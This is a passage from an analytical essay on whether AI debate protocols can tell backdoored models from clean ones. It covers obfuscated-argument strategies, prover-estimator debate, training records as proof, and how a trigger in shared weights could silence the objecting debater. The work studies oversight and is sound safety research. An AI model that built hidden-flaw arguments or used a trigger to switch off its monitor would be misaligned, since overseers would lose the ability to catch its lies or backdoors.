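- if the model has a backdoor, an honest Bob keeps the probability of that verdict to at most s, whatever Alice does.

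Suppose an honest Alice, who argues as she would for a clean model, debates an honest Bob about a model of unknown origin, and the judge says "clean" with probability at least c if the model is clean and at most s if it has a backdoor. Together, the debaters and the judge form a test that distinguishes the two kinds of model with an advantage of at least c − s. But if they are all efficient, and the backdoor is undetectable to anyone with their level of access, no such test can have more than a negligible advantage. The gap between c and s must therefore be negligible, so the debate can't reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

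This step from undetectability to debate is an inference from the two definitions, not a theorem quoted from the literature. It implies that if honest defenders of clean models win 95% of their debates, a liar who copies their arguments also wins 95%, up to a negligible difference. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, with a distance of 1% between honest and dishonest models, the liar wins at least 94% of debates, even if everyone has unlimited computing power. The same reasoning applies when a single AI system must convince a judge, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies as an alternative to debate.

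If the claim that a model is clean goes unrefuted in the debate, the judge should therefore leave the odds that it is true unchanged. A client should do the same after a model passes a scan, if every backdoor is undetectable.

A judge could also rule that the question can't be settled. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In their example, Alice says that a game will go on too long to settle in 100 moves, and she succeeds if Bob can't force a win in that many. In the backdoor debate, she could say that nobody can tell from queries whether the model is clean, and cite the 2022 proof. Bob could defeat her only by producing a trigger. Her answer would be correct for both models, but the bank would still not know whether to use the classifier. Irving and colleagues also warn that debate is useless if the best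 strategy is always to argue that we can never know anything for certain.

### Obfuscated arguments

Researchers found a related problem when they tried debate with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem, which is unrelated to program obfuscation. The debaters argued about physics questions, and Barnes and Christiano think such arguments were possible for all the questions they studied.

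They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it has no prime factors can pick a number X and argue that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without locating a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

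They also give a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the debater need not know which. The debater can then split each of them in the same way, using another statement whose truth is uncertain. After 20 rounds, there are about a million statements, and exactly one of them is false. A judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find no error, just as with an honest argument of the same length.

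Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because a false conclusion would require many flaws. They expect debate between polynomial-time debaters to reach only the class MA, which consists roughly of questions whose answers have a short proof that a judge can check using randomness. As far as anyone knows, MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

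The backdoor debate is worse in one respect, because when a backdoor is undetectable, Bob doesn't know whether Alice's claim is false. With RSA-2048, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, even though neither can find the error, so a better protocol might get them to reveal what they know.

### Protocols for debaters with limited time

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is called doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. It guarantees that the honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited time. In its simplest form, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning, the other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the reasoning is. The protocol could be used to check a long legal contract in which a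 misplaced comma could cost millions.

Alice must be able to write an argument that a patient human could have checked in full. If the question is whether a solution exists, she must also supply one. The claim that a model has a trigger can meet both requirements, but the debater arguing for it needs the trigger, because the trigger is the solution. The claim that a model has no trigger doesn't meet the first requirement, because checking each setting of a 512-bit block separately would take about 10¹⁵⁴ steps, and no one knows a shorter argument that would work for models in general.

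Writing everything out can also be impractical for other questions, because the version of a computation that humans can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the AI system's own version is short (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore returned to splitting claims, but with different roles. Alice breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they continue until they reach a step that a human can judge. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, but she earns it only if she got the direction right.

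Suppose Alice hides one false statement among ten subclaims and doesn't know herself which it is. Bob can say that each one is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. An obfuscated argument therefore gains her almost nothing, and Bob needs only somewhat more computation than she does.

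An honest Alice is sure to win only under conditions that the claim "clean" doesn't meet:

- **She must be able to answer.** For nearly all inputs, she has to give the right answer to the main question and to every subclaim. An efficient Alice who could do that for Snoogle's models would be a backdoor detector, and the proofs show that there isn't one.
- **Her argument must be stable.** If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for a modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, "most studies find that it works" has ρ = 4. An error in any one study hardly matters.

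"No block works" is true only if both halves of the claim are true, so an error in either half makes the whole claim false. That gives ρ = 2, the worst possible value for two subclaims. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formula, the reward that separates truth from lies then shrinks by half in each round. In a debate with 512 rounds, training would need around 10¹⁵⁴ debates before the rewards taught Alice anything. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and they corrected the main theorem in July 2026.)

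If an honest Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol errs on the side of safety and rejects her true claim along with the false ones. That is reasonable, but it was already one of the judge's two unsatisfactory options.

Even this safety holds only on average over many questions. If one model in 100 has an undetectable backdoor, Bob's best estimate is that each model is 99% likely to be clean. Alice then earns about 99% of the full reward by calling every model clean, even though she is wrong about every backdoored one. If half the models had backdoors, she would earn only about half the reward, and the developers would at least know that something was wrong.

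### Arguing about one application

Alice could claim only that a particular application is not a trigger. In some cases, the judge doesn't need to settle that, because the bank mainly wants to know whether the applicant should get the loan. Debate is designed for such questions. In an example from the 2023 paper, Alice decides whether a scientific study has a clear flaw and predicts what share of human raters would agree with her, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the actual share is close enough to her prediction. Loan officers could settle a disputed application in the same way, and they wouldn't need to know whether a trigger or an ordinary mistake had caused a bad approval.

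This works only if somebody is checking when the trigger arrives. In the design by Irving and colleagues, debates happen during training, and the deployed system can answer without one. In the 2023 version, Bob keeps running after deployment without a human judge, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. However, the simplest way to match the two debaters' strength is to give them the same weights. If those weights came from Snoogle, a trigger that corrupts Alice's answer could also stop Bob from objecting.

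Some answers are also hard to judge on their merits, such as a decision on a borderline applicant. Bob would then have to show what a clean model would have output. He could relearn the function, as the runtime defences do, but no efficient method can do this for all circuits, and a debate between efficient debaters couldn't either.

### Making the claimant prove it

The judge could also require Alice to supply a training record and reject her claim if she has none. This avoids the dilemma, because only an honest trainer can produce a faultless record that also certifies the random numbers.

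Doubly-efficient debate suits this claim well. The training record serves as the full argument, Bob recomputes the training and names a faulty step, and the judge checks that step. Bob needs about as much computation as the original training, which is a lot but feasible, whereas searching for a trigger is infeasible. If Bob names no faulty step, his silence is now evidence for the claim, because an honest Bob would have found any mistake.

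Alice would then have proved only that the stated procedure produced the model. The two could also debate whether someone had poisoned the data, but Bob would need to recognise the poisoned documents. The rule also puts an honest publisher who kept no record in the same position as Snoogle, and most models downloaded today come without such a record.

### A debater who knows

Bob could win if he knew what Snoogle had planted. Irving and colleagues note that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. But even if Bob is as intelligent as Alice, that doesn't give him the backdoor key, which is a secret that Snoogle chose at random.

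They also suggest letting each debater read the other's activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. If Alice knew the key, Bob might be able to read it from her activations and show it to the judge. Snoogle can prevent this by not telling her the key. She could then defend the model in good faith, with no lie for Bob to discover.

Using the suspect model as a debater may help if it learned its bad behaviour in training, since it might contain some information about what triggers that behaviour. It wouldn't help with a signature check or with the transformers that Draguns and colleagues built, because no efficient procedure can extract a trigger from either.

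That leaves people, such as an employee of Snoogle or a customer who has bought a triggered application. If one of them gave Bob the key to a statistically undetectable backdoor, Bob could win by showing the judge that the key worked. The judge couldn't be sure that Snoogle had planted the backdoor, because a bank that had supplied the random numbers itself could have planted it and then accused Snoogle.
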